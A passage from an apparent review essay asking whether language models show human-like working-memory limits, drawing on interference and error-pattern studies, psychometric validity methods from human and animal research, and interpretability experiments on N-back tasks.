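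The text doesn't fade while a model reads, so it is also unclear which human delay the model's test should correspond to. The human experiments measure interference against control pairs, whereas Chattaraj and Raj compare first values directly with latest values. Part of their gap could exist because one question is easier than the other.

There is a good reason to suspect this. The stream opens with one value for each of the 46 categories, so all the first values are in the first 46 lines. The latest values are scattered. If the updates are freely shuffled, a reader going backwards from the end would need to look at an average of about

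$$46 \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{46}\right) \approx 203$$

lines to find one value for every category. A person with a printed copy would probably find the first values easier too.

The models also faced far more updates than people did. With three values per category, the load closest to the human experiments, the models averaged about 94% on both questions. The gap between the questions appears only at higher loads, for which these human studies provide no comparison. Chattaraj and Raj have good evidence that older models were less accurate on the latest value in this test, but not that models reverse the human order.

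Chattaraj and Raj suggest that later values partly overwrite earlier ones, especially in smaller models. This explanation is also doubtful, because each position in these transformers reads only the positions before it, so later text cannot change the vectors already computed for earlier values. Any damage has to happen when the model reads those vectors to produce an answer. Chattaraj and Raj call their explanations unconfirmed and accept that a single mechanism might cause both kinds of failure.

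### What newer models get wrong

Simple lists of updates are no longer difficult for some newer models. With 256 old values in the list, GPT-4o (2024) gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts in *When Context Changes*, even when allowed to reason briefly. GPT-5 (2025) and a Gemini model each got all 36 right. The difference from GPT-4o is far too large to be luck, although a model with a true error rate of 8% would still get all 36 right about one time in twenty.

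Models still make mistakes on longer and more complicated histories. The same researchers gave two 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, then asked what was in a particular slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Claude's responses hit the output limit before finishing. Both models got all 40 right when the text stated the final contents directly.

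These failures are weaker evidence of a memory limit than Qwen's old values, because a model could get a move wrong without having forgotten anything. Each move depends on the moves before it, so one slip can spoil the final answer. If every slip did so, an error rate of only 0.07% per operation would bring the score down to 9 out of 40.

Load effects are often hard to find on tests pitched at human ability. Wang and colleagues used ten memory tests, including word recognition, questions about stories, and routes on a memorised map. In one test, the subject reads statements such as "Alice lives in New York" and "Alice moved to Boston" and has to say who lives where. Under ordinary instructions, the models, including smaller ones such as Qwen3 8B (2025), were close to perfect on all ten tests.

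Such scores show that these models lack a human-sized limit on these tests, though the models may still have a limit at higher loads. Any signature that depends on making mistakes will also be difficult to study with these tests.

### Matching the score without matching the errors

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the models forget. Telling them to act like people with limited memory usually had little effect. Giving each model a notebook with four entries, following Nelson Cowan's estimate of human working memory capacity, worked better. The model read the material, wrote its notes, and answered from the notes alone.

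They measured the resemblance to people by comparing the spread of scores. If $F_H(t)$ is the share of people who score t or less, and $F_M(t)$ is the same share for runs of the model, the distance between them is

$$W = \int \left| F_H(t) - F_M(t) \right| dt$$

with scores scaled to run from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means that the two sets of scores are identical. The notebook reduced this distance considerably on several tests, but it did not always lead models to forget the same things as people. The formula can't detect such a difference, because a person who misses questions 1 to 5 and a model that misses questions 6 to 10 get the same score.

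Leong, Tomlin and Linzen (2026), in *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators*, looked at the errors themselves. In an October 2026 study, 201 people listened to short passages about invented things, such as a fruit called the Mirelon, and answered questions about them. Each question had four statements, and listeners had to select all the true ones and no others. Some passages repeated each fact in different words, while others added a second paragraph about a similar thing, such as another fruit.

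People got 47% of the questions exactly right. Repetition raised this by about 11 percentage points, and the competing paragraph lowered it by about 5. Leong and colleagues gave transcripts of the passages to 27 models from seven families. Models that could see the whole passage while answering were more accurate than people, and repetition and the competing paragraph had almost no effect on them. Some models that had to answer from brief notes matched people on overall accuracy and on the size of both effects.

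But the errors were different, which Leong and colleagues summarise as people misremembering and models forgetting. People often accepted false statements, and hearing the competing paragraph raised the rate from 10.9% to 14.4%. All but the smallest models rarely accepted false statements, but they failed to select true ones, and the typical model missed more of these after the competing paragraph.

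The models also had difficulty with different questions than people did. When Leong and colleagues compared two groups of people who had heard different versions of the passages, question difficulty correlated at 0.88 between the groups, where 1 would be perfect agreement. No model's correlation with people was nearly as high.

In one cruder condition, the model listed up to twelve facts from a passage, and the software deleted all but four at random. This matched people's accuracy and both effects as well as any other method did. Nobody thinks human memory deletes facts at random, so even matching people on all three is poor evidence for a shared process.

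The comparison has limits. People heard the passages while models read them, so some human errors may come from unfamiliar names being hard to catch by ear. The models that worked from notes forgot because the software removed the passage, so their errors reflect the notes they wrote, not how well a model uses text it can still see.

### Signatures learned from human text

A language model might also show a human pattern of error because it learned from text that people wrote. Qwen3-30B-Thinking imitated a forgetful person when asked to, but a model could also imitate people without being asked. For example, if writers tend to put important facts first, a model could learn to rely more on the beginning of a text. It would then show primacy without having a memory that works like ours.

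*Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) reports a test in which models recalled facts from different places in a list. All the models showed primacy, but only some showed recency, and two versions of Pythia differed. The results show that the pattern is common, but they don't explain what causes it.

One way to test whether primacy comes from human text is to train networks without it. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) reports primacy in non-transformer networks trained on a simple memory task, which gave them no human bias to copy. Human text is therefore not necessary for primacy, although it could still be the cause in language models.

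The same study argues that primacy in transformers must come from the data or the task, because the architecture treats all positions alike apart from the position labels it adds. This seems too strong for models in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In these models, every later token can attend to the first token, but no earlier token can attend to the last. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that this imbalance favours early material, which would be a third source of primacy besides human memory and human text.

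Similarity effects offer another possible test. People confuse letters that sound alike, apparently because they repeat the letters silently. If a model trained only on text confused B with D more often than B with K, researchers should suspect that it had learned the sounds or the typical mistakes from human writing before concluding that it rehearses letters as people do. A similarity effect based on how the software splits text into tokens would be harder to explain as imitation, because people don't read in tokens.

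### Judging a mixed record

Most models will show some human patterns of error but not others. Many models, like people, give old values in place of newer ones, but performance in Wang and Sun's models did not level off as it does in people. Which old values intrude also varies between studies. With three values per category, Chattaraj and Raj found that wrong answers to the latest-value question came mostly from the start of the sequence. In *When Context Changes*, Qwen2.5 7B most often gave the value just before the current one.

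Some patterns are much more informative than others, so simply counting matches and mismatches is a poor way to judge such a record. A better method is to write down, before testing, how likely each pattern is under each explanation, and then multiply the ratios of those likelihoods. In the invented example, the increase in missed matches brought the odds on a memory limit to 2 to 1. A second pattern with the same ratio of 8 would bring them to 16 to 1. If that second pattern failed to appear, the odds would fall to about 4 to 9, so one informative mismatch can undo most of the effect of one informative match.

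Multiplying is valid only if each result adds new information. Repeating the same list of updates with new words may make a result more reliable, but it doesn't provide a second signature. Leong and colleagues' three matches also don't count as separate signatures, because one program that deleted facts at random produced all three.

Researchers also need enough data to conclude that a signature is missing. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* makes this point about animal research, where a statistically nonsignificant result may mean either that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to find it. The paper proposes Bayesian analysis, which can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. Small samples should be harder to justify in studies of language models, because researchers can run a model many times.

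Mixed evidence may still support a narrower claim than the original one. There is good evidence that interference between old and new values affects Qwen2.5 7B, and the lack of a human-like plateau in other models doesn't weaken it. The plateau matters much more for the claim that a model's limit works like a human one.

Researchers also need to keep results from different models separate. Otherwise, they could combine a load effect from Pythia, old-value errors from Qwen2.5 7B and primacy from GPT-3.5 Turbo into a convincing case for a human-like working memory that no single model has.

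## Checking whether different measures agree

Even if a model made all the typical human errors on the N-back task, that one task wouldn't show whether they came from a limited working memory or from something specific to comparing letters in a sequence. Psychologists separate these possibilities by giving the same subjects several different tests. If the tests measure the same capacity, subjects who do well on one should tend to do well on the others.

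The usual measure of agreement is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the scores on two tests rise together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if subjects who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between measures of different constructs. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a new construct needs both kinds of evidence, because proposing it implies that it differs from constructs already in use.

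A classic failure is a test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s. Its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, and with subtests of ordinary mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. Because they generally correlated more strongly with mental alertness than with one another, they showed no sign of measuring a separate ability. Someone who saw only the correlations among the social intelligence subtests might have taken them as weak support for the construct.

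Campbell and Fiske also pointed out that every test combines a construct with a method, and that the method can affect scores more than the construct does. In a 1937 study of animal drives, a researcher measured hunger and thirst by how much the animals ran in an activity wheel. The two measures correlated at 0.87, about as well as the hunger measure correlated with a repeat of itself (0.83). Hunger measured in the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in a different apparatus, an obstruction box.

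To detect this, researchers need at least two constructs and at least two methods. Campbell and Fiske put all the correlations in one table, which they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Here is a small invented one for language models, covering memory and inhibition (holding back a tempting but wrong response), each tested in two formats. In the chat format the items arrive one message at a time, and in the quiz format they appear together in one multiple-choice question.

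| | Memory, chat | Memory, quiz | Inhibition, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, quiz | 0.55 | | |
| Inhibition, chat | 0.60 | 0.30 | |
| Inhibition, quiz | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The memory and inhibition tests in the chat format correlate at 0.60, more than the 0.55 between the chat and quiz memory tests. A model's memory score in chat therefore predicts its inhibition score in chat better than it predicts its memory score in the quiz. This weakens the convergent evidence from the two memory tests, even though their correlation looks good on its own and exceeds the 0.30 between tests that share neither construct nor format.

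We can estimate how much each ingredient contributes if we assume that every score is a sum of independent parts. Let g be the share of the variation that all four tests have in common, c the share that comes from the construct and f the share that comes from the format. Then

$$g = 0.30, \qquad g + c = 0.55, \qquad g + f = 0.60$$

so c is 0.25 and f is 0.30. Format accounts for more of the differences between these models than memory does, and something common to all the tests accounts for as much as format.

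The memory tests could still have some value despite this result. Campbell and Fiske thought that most tests of individual differences probably failed the same comparison. They asked instead for evidence that two measures of a construct share something beyond their methods. The invented tests provide some of that evidence, since 0.55 is well above 0.30.

### Triangulation in animal research

Animal researchers often call the search for convergent evidence "triangulation", and they have done it both well and badly. *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998) reviewed claims that apes and monkeys understand what others see, want or believe. In one anecdote, a female baboon groomed a male until he lolled back, then snatched his antelope carcass and ran. She may have meant to deceive him, but she may instead have learned that snatching food from animals in that posture tends to work,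 or the timing may have been chance.

Defenders of the mental explanation often admitted that each finding could be explained another way, but argued that the findings together favoured the mental explanation. Heyes discusses this argument under the heading "Procrastination", because it may have delayed experiments that could distinguish between the explanations.

As with signatures, several ambiguous findings make a stronger case than one only if each provides new information. If associative learning alone could explain all of them, the later findings add little to the first.

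A better kind of triangulation tests the same construct with a task that looks different. In an experiment that Heyes describes, chimpanzees chose between two trainers who pointed at containers. One trainer had hidden the food, while the other had been out of the room. Some of the chimpanzees learned to follow the trainer who knew where the food was. The experimenters then kept both trainers in the room and put a paper bag over one trainer's head while a third person hid the food. A chimpanzee that understood seeing should have ignored the trainer with the bag from the start. The chimpanzees instead began the new trials at chance, so they had probably just learned a second rule, about bags. Their average accuracy over all 30 new trials was about as good as before, which made it look as if they understood seeing.

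### Testing for a shared ability

In *Comparative psychometrics*, Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues (2018) wanted animal researchers to use differences between individuals more systematically. They recommended first finding tests that produce the errors the construct predicts, then checking that individuals get similar scores when tested again, and only then checking whether tests of the same construct agree. They applied the last step to existing studies of inhibition in animals and found no clear pattern that would support a common ability.

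They also describe how much the answer can depend on the choice of tests. One battery of 15 tests was designed to compare social with physical cognition. When researchers analysed the scores of 106 chimpanzees and 105 children, the tests did not divide into those two groups, although tests of spatial ability grouped together in both species. A later study of 99 other chimpanzees used 13 of the tests and a different statistical method, and found that the social tests did form a separate group.

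Völter, Reindl and colleagues (2022), in *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, then designed a study for this purpose. They gave nine tests without verbal instructions to 185 children aged three to five and 55 chimpanzees. Three tests measured working memory, three measured inhibition and three measured attention shifting (switching to a new rule or feature). In one memory test, participants had to remember which of four boxes held a reward while finding another reward in an identical set. The second task lowered the children's accuracy from 85% to 56% and the chimpanzees' from 60% to 38%, which is the interference a working memory test should produce.

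Most of the tests showed the expected errors, but the correlations between tests were low to moderate in both species. Tests of different functions correlated as strongly as tests of the same function. The researchers used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden variables behind a set of correlations. They found no evidence that the three working memory tests shared a factor of their own, or that the tests of either other function did. They found some sign of an ability common to all nine tests, but could not determine conclusively whether there were one, two or three factors. The sample of only 55 chimpanzees also made the individual correlations imprecise.

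A characteristic pattern of results on one test doesn't guarantee that other tests will agree, and disagreement doesn't always mean the tests are noisy. *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence*, from Neuroscience News, reports that Manuel Bohn and colleagues gave six tests to 48 great apes over a year and a half. Individual differences were fairly stable on most of the tests. Scores on the non-social tests correlated with one another, but scores on the social tests didn't correlate with one another or with the non-social scores. "Social cognition" may be a useful category for human abilities but not for those of apes, and human categories applied to language models could fail in the same way.

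### N-back and memory span in people

N-back scores have often agreed poorly with scores on other working memory tests. *Working Memory, Attention Control, and the N-Back Task* (Kane, Conway and colleagues, 2007) compared n-back with operation span, in which people check sums while remembering words. Among 129 students, none of the eight scores from the 2-back test correlated reliably with operation span. Only two of the eight from the 3-back test did, at 0.22 and 0.17. A correlation of 0.22 means the two tests share about 5% of their variation.

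Noise can hide agreement, since no test correlates perfectly even with itself. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 would mean no noise. The 3-back score behind the 0.22 had a reliability of 0.81. If we assume a rather poor 0.70 for operation span, the corrected correlation is

$$\frac{0.22}{\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.70}} \approx 0.29$$

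which is still low. The students also made more false alarms on lures, so the test did produce interference of the expected kind. And both tests predicted scores on a test of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, but each predicted a different part of the variation. Kane and colleagues concluded that the two do not mainly reflect a single construct.

A later meta-analysis, *Complex span and n-back measures of working memory* (Redick and Lindsey, 2013), again found a weak relationship between the two measures. *A task is a task is a task* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger, 2014) gives the average correlation in that meta-analysis as 0.20.

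Many language models repeat fifty digits almost without error but still do worse on N-back tasks as N rises. In people, a good memory span is also only a weak guide to N-back performance. Even if the subject were human, we could therefore infer little about performance on other working memory tests from an N-back capacity of three, which Gong, Wan and Wang (2023) reported for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Batteries of tests for language models

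Early research on models relied heavily on N-back. In *Working Memory Identifies Reasoning Limits in Language Models*, Zhang, Jian and colleagues (2024) used it to argue that models struggle to hold and process information even as they get larger, and that this limits their reasoning. A single kind of test can't establish that the same limit affects both N-back performance and reasoning, because something unrelated to reasoning may have caused the models' trouble with N-back.

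De Langis and colleagues gave their six models from 2024 a broader set of tests. Besides N-back and digit span, it included operation span and reading span, in which the subject judges whether sentences make sense while remembering words. It also included two tests of abilities other than memory. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the subject works out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. In the flanker task, the subject responds to the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB and ignores the letters around it.

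| Model (2024) | 3-back | Operation span | Reading span | 15 digits backwards | Card sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 93% | 97% | 21% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69% | 92% | 98% | 59% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 99% | 92% | 18% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 99% | 94% | 83% | 31% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85% | 96% | 66% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen2 72B | 70% | 93% | 97% | 51% | 32% |
| People (approximate) | 75% | 53% | 48% | 0% | 77% |

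The models beat people on the span tests, often by a wide margin, but did far worse than people at card sorting. On the flanker task, they got 40% to 60% right when the surrounding letters matched the other response, compared with 93% to 96% for people. De Langis and colleagues conclude that these models have strong memory and weak control.

The two kinds of score do differ, but this isn't yet discriminant evidence in Campbell and Fiske's sense. A class may do well in spelling and badly in calculus even if its best spellers are also its best calculus students. To show that memory and control are separate in models, researchers would have to find that models with better memory do not tend to have better control.

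The scores in the table can neither support nor refute a common working memory capacity, because the correlations between the memory tests depend too much on one of the six models. With all six included, the correlation is −0.04 between 3-back and backward digits, −0.28 between operation span and reading span, and −0.72 between 3-back and reading span, which would count strongly against a single construct. Without Qwen2 7B, the −0.72 becomes −0.14 and the −0.04 becomes 0.72. Forward digit span doesn't help because nearly every model got a perfect score, leaving almost no differences to correlate.

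Measures may also agree because they share a format. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models do badly on both N-back and card sorting because both require constant updating. But both tests also run over many turns of conversation, and a long conversation might hurt performance by itself. A test of updating in a single message, or a long conversation that required no updating, would help separate the two explanations.

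The card-sorting results also changed between two versions of the research. In the 2025 version, de Langis and colleagues reported that the six models followed the previous rule in 31% to 50% of their answers. In the 2026 version, the same models did so in only 2% to 9% of answers under the basic instructions, and most of their errors were of other kinds. The earlier results suggest that the models could not stop using an old rule, while the later ones suggest that they never learned a rule. A test's agreement with other tests is hard to interpret until its own results are consistent.

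### Newer models and a general factor

Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten newer models, mostly from 2025, on spatial working memory, card sorting and pattern reasoning. The models did best on card sorting, where more of them reached the human range than on the other tests. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the models were newer, most of them could reason at length before answering, and the scoring was different. But it shows that the claim "language models lack cognitive flexibility" is too broad.

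Answer format also affected these models' scores. In the pattern test, they had to find the missing piece in a grid of symbols, either by picking one of eight options or by writing the answer. Without the options, Grok 4 Fast fell from 69% to 55.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 56% to 38.5%, while GPT-5 rose from 54% to 60.5%. On the same items, GPT-5 therefore ranked last of the three with options and first without them.

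Haznitrama and colleagues checked whether their tests measured the intended abilities by correlating each test with an existing benchmark that seemed to require the same ability.

| Test | Matching benchmark | Correlation | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial working memory, text | Questions about long passages | 0.43 | 10 |
| Pattern reasoning, images | ARC-AGI 2, a set of visual puzzles | 0.87 | 6 |
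| Card sorting, text | Switching between tasks | 0.24 | 10 |

Only the pattern reasoning result was statistically significant. With ten models, the working memory test's correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8, so the test might agree well with its partner or not at all. The average of the three tests correlated at 0.86 with an average of eleven general benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues take this as support for their tests. It does support using them to predict how capable a model is overall, but it is a reason for concern if they are meant to measure separate abilities. The evidence for a separate ability is strongest for the pattern test on images, which hardly correlated with the general average (0.09).

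They also ran a factor analysis on the scores of 156 models on ten common benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation, which they call strong evidence for a "general capability". This is a good reason to doubt that the ten benchmarks measure ten different things, but it doesn't show what the factor represents. A factor summarizes correlations, and anything that raises all the scores together will produce one.

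### Why models are poor stand-ins for people

The most obvious candidate is model size. Larger models usually get more training too, and they tend to do better at almost everything. If size or training correlated at about 0.87 with each of the ten benchmarks, that alone would produce a factor accounting for about 75% (0.87²) of the variation, even if the benchmarks shared no underlying psychological ability.

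The same problem affects a single pair of tests. Suppose two memory tests correlate at 0.6 across a set of models, and size correlates at 0.8 with the first test and 0.7 with the second. The partial correlation estimates how well the tests would agree among models of the same size:

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.8^2)(1 - 0.7^2)}} = \frac{0.04}{0.43} \approx 0.09$$

Model size explains nearly all the agreement between the measures. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies correlate for a similar reason, since both increase with age. Model size may also explain the link that Xiong and colleagues report between N-back and benchmark scores.

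Holding size constant can also remove some of the evidence for the construct, if larger models do better on both tests because they have better working memory. Researchers should therefore report the correlation with and without the correction, and explain why they expect larger models to do better.

Model size also affects some tests more than others. In de Langis and colleagues' study, the number of parameters correlated at 0.82 with average span performance, and the larger model in each family was better at repeating digits backwards. On 3-back, the larger model did better only in the Llama family. The larger models ran in a compressed form to save computer memory, which may have lowered their scores. Chattaraj and Raj's two interference scores correlated only weakly across models, so some differences between models do not simply reflect overall capability.

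Models are also far less independent of one another than the people in a psychological study. Members of a family share a design and much of their training data, and developers sometimes train one model on the output of another. For instance, one of de Langis and colleagues' reasoning models was a Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. If forty models came from four families and the members of each family were nearly identical, a researcher would have closer to four observations than forty. One family with an unusual training method could then create or hide a correlation.

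Animal researchers face the same difficulty with species. In *Comparative psychometrics*, Völter and colleagues warn that a correlation between species does not validate a construct for individuals within a species, because one species may do better on every test just because it is more motivated. In the 2022 study, Völter and colleagues compared each chimpanzee with the average for its own site, so that differences between sites could not produce the correlations. A study of many models could likewise compare each model with its family's average. Better still, researchers could train many copies of one small model on the same data from different random starting points, and see whether the copies that do better on one memory test also do better on another.

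### Whether the standard is too strict

A defender of working memory in models could reply that many constructs in human psychology would also fail this test. N-back and operation span scores barely correlate in people, and common tests of human inhibition correlate poorly too. Working memory tests given to children and chimpanzees did not form a factor of their own. Few psychologists conclude from this that people have no working memory, so it would be unfair to reject the construct for models on the same evidence.

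This reply is right that weak correlations between tests don't rule out a common mechanism. A trait can correlate with others only if individuals differ in it. The number of hearts a person has, for example, correlates with nothing because nearly everyone has one. If all the models in a study had the same mechanism working equally well, differences in their scores would come from other sources, and the tests might not correlate at all.

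But human working memory is also supported by evidence that doesn't depend on these correlations. Some patients with brain injuries lose working memory and keep other kinds of memory, while others show the reverse. Operation span and similar tests also predict reasoning ability well. Claims about models have much less of this independent support, so weak agreement between measures weakens them more. The human results are also a reason to use narrower terms for both people and models. If N-back and span tests measure different things in people, a model's results on them should not be grouped under a single term either.

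Researchers can also check whether measures agree within a single model by changing one condition and seeing which tests it affects. De Langis and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to reason at length before answering. Accuracy on the difficult flanker strings rose from 47% to 91%, but card sorting under the basic instructions fell from 31% to 14%. If one weakness in "control" had caused both low scores, we might expect whatever raised the first to raise the second too. The comparison is imperfect because the reasoning model often failed to finish its reasoning on the card-sorting test and the extra training may have changed other things. But it avoids treating a handful of related models as a population of individuals.

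## Testing a simpler mechanism inside the model

When a language model's weights are public, researchers can change the process they want to explain as well as the conditions of the test, which is rarely possible with people. They can switch off one part of the network, or erase one piece of information partway through the computation, and then ask the same question again. Several groups have used such interventions to find out why N-back scores fall as N rises, even though every letter stays in the context window.

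According to the precision account, a model cannot concentrate its attention weights on the letter N positions back, so it also reads neighboring letters. According to the competing interference account, the model finds the right letter, but the content of other letters corrupts its decision.

The precision and interference accounts both explain why a lure can make a model wrongly report a match. Suppose a 2-back sequence ends with T, K, M, T. The model should compare the last T with the K, and the T three letters back is a lure. On the precision account, some of the attention weight meant for the K goes to the T next to it. On the interference account, the weight goes to the K, but the vector the model uses to decide still contains traces of the earlier T.

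### The precision account

The precision account comes from *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024), in which Gong and Zhang trained very small transformers from scratch on only N-back sequences. Their main model had one layer with one attention head, and they trained 50 copies of it for each N. During training, the head's attention weight gradually shifted to the letter N positions back. At higher N, accuracy was lower and the attention weights were more spread out, and Gong and Zhang proposed that the spread caused the decline.

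The evidence was only correlational. Accuracy and the attention weight on the correct letter both rose during training, as would anything else that improves with practice. Part of the increase in spread at higher N may also come from the measure, which summed the spread of attention over all 24 positions. The first N letters have no letter N positions back, so a higher N means more positions with no correct letter to attend to. Most versions of the model with a second layer or extra attention heads also scored over 95% on every N-back task.

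The arithmetic behind the account is sound, though. Suppose the score of the right letter, the target, is at least Δ higher than the score of each of K other positions. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for attention weights by the target's term leaves 1 on top, and each rival adds at most $e^{-\Delta}$ to the bottom. The target's weight is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + K e^{-\Delta}}$$

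At the last letter of a 24-letter sequence, the target has 23 rivals. A lead of Δ = 3 then guarantees the target a weight of only 0.47. A lead of 5 guarantees 0.87, and guaranteeing 0.95 takes a lead of about 6.1.

Longer texts dilute the weights further. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that in a standard transformer with a fixed vocabulary, every attention weight must shrink towards zero as the number of tokens grows, because the scores cannot grow without limit. They also measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each head of two 2024 Gemma models as they read a file of about 4,000 tokens. The gap averaged about 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter one.

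Substituting the whole gap for Δ gives the largest weight any single token could receive. With a gap of 5.7, that weight is 0.93 among 24 positions but only 0.07 among 4,000. The largest gap in the smaller Gemma was 14.8, so some heads can be much more selective.

Dilution alone doesn't explain why scores fall as N rises, because K depends on the length of the text, not N. At the last letter of a 24-letter sequence, there are 23 competing letters in both 1-back and 6-back. The precision account therefore needs a further assumption, that the target's lead over its neighbours shrinks as N rises. This would happen if a model were worse at distinguishing six back from five back than two back from one back.

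### The interference account

Xiong and colleagues proposed the interference account after studying a range of pretrained models. The models' errors were biased towards recent items, and their internal vectors held overlapping representations of several items instead of a clean copy of the right one. To answer correctly, a model therefore had to suppress the irrelevant content. When the researchers suppressed some of it, performance improved.

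This was some evidence for interference, but it did not rule out imprecise attention weights. A model that read neighbouring letters by mistake would also make errors biased towards them, and erasing those letters would also improve its accuracy. Average attention weights don't distinguish between the two explanations either. Gong points out that the average peaks at the target and includes some weight on its neighbours, but it doesn't show where the weight went on the trials that a model got wrong.

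The accounts do make different predictions about those trials.

| Question | Precision account | Interference account |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the attention weights go when the model errs? | Largely to the wrong letters | Mostly to the target |
| Does the model contain the information it needs? | Not in a clear form | Yes |
| Does concentrating the attention weights help? | Yes, a lot | Hardly |
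| Does erasing the content of other letters help? | Yes | Yes, far more than concentrating the weights |

### Probing, ablation and content removal

Researchers test what information a model's internal vectors contain by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one fact from those vectors. If a probe can predict from the vector at the current letter whether the letter two back was the same, the vector contains that information. A flexible enough probe may learn patterns that have nothing to do with the fact, so researchers also train it on random labels and check that it does much worse.

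A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives an example from an image model that counts squares and rectangles. In the model's last layers, probes could read the total from the vectors at the objects' positions with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those vectors no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the same positions did change the answer, even though probes read the total from them poorly.

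*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, cites evidence that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance. The low attention weights that Hu and Lewis found in Llama 3.1 70B, their best model on N-back, should therefore be interpreted with similar caution.

Researchers therefore intervene in the model. In ablation, they replace an attention head's output with its average over many inputs, which removes what that head contributes to a particular trial. If the score drops, the model was relying on that head, but the head may still matter even if the score doesn't drop, because other parts of the model can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one layer of attention heads in a language model, a later layer appeared to take over its function.

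In activation patching, a related method, researchers copy the output of one part of the model from one run into another. For example, they can run the model on two sequences with opposite answers, copy a single head's output from the first run into the second, and see how far this moves the second answer towards the first.

Content removal is more selective than ablation, because it erases one kind of information and leaves the rest of the vector alone. If the information lies along a direction w, researchers subtract that part of the vector h:

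$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If a vector is (3, 4) and its first number encodes the letter, full removal gives (0, 4) and half removal gives (1.5, 4). *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this kind of test for language models and found that a high probe score often did not mean a model used the information.

Any damage to a network may lower its score, so an experiment that removes information needs a control. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two controls, which check that removing the same amount of random information does less harm and that putting the erased information back restores performance. Barez and colleagues add that removal may leave traces of its target or erase other information as well.

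### Where the attention weights go on errors

In October 2026, Gong used all of these methods to test the two accounts against each other. The tests covered fifteen GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models (2019 to 2024) with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt began with three solved sequences. The test sequence that followed included the correct answer to every earlier letter, so a model's mistakes could not affect its later answers.

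Median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.52 at N = 6. The decline also affected the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, whose d′ fell from 4.28 to 1.15. At 2-back, the models answered "match" to a median of 79% of the lures one position away from the target, but to only 4% of other non-matches. Task drift doesn't explain the decline, because a rule for a different N fitted the answers better in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at N = 4 or above.

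Gong then used activation patching to find the attention heads that mattered most. Each model ran on two sequences that differed only in the target letter, which reversed the correct answer. At 2-back, copying a single head's output from one run into the other restored between 16% and 73% of the difference between the runs, depending on the model.

Gong then checked where the five most important heads' attention weight went when a model missed a true match. Gong counted the weight as on target if the target's line in the prompt received at least as much as each adjacent line. The weight was off target on a median of only 16% of misses at 2-back, 7% at 3-back and 8% at 4-back. On 41% to 57% of misses, the weight was on target but the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer. On 27% to 43%, the output pointed to the right answer but later layers lost it.

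These medians are good evidence against the precision account for most of the models, but they don't show that Qwen2.5 14B is an exception. In that model, the weight was off target on 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. Gong also left GPT-2 Large out of the medians because its top heads put hardly any weight on the target or its neighbours. The larger models spread the task over more heads, so the top five may not represent what Qwen2.5 14B does. If they don't, this analysis provides little evidence about the largest model, which is also the closest in size to the models people use now.

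The definition of "on target" is also lenient. A head that put 34% of its weight on the target and 33% on each neighbour would count as on target, although it would be badly blurred by the standards of the precision account.

Lure errors looked quite different from misses. On 91% to 96% of lure errors, a neighbouring line received more weight than the target. This seems to favour the precision account, but Gong has another explanation. The heads apparently put weight wherever the current letter appeared before, which is the target on a true match and the lure on a lure trial. The model's mistake would then be treating the lure as a match, not putting weight on it. If Gong is right, the heads should put just as much weight on lures that a model correctly rejects, which would be easy to check.

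### Information the models don't use

To reject a lure, a model needs information about how far back the earlier copy was. Gong trained probes to tell true matches from lures using the vector at the current letter. Both the probes and the models' own preference for "match" were scored by how often a random match gets a higher value than a random lure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' preference scored a median of 0.63 at 2-back and 0.58 at 3-back, while the probes scored 1.00 and 0.98.

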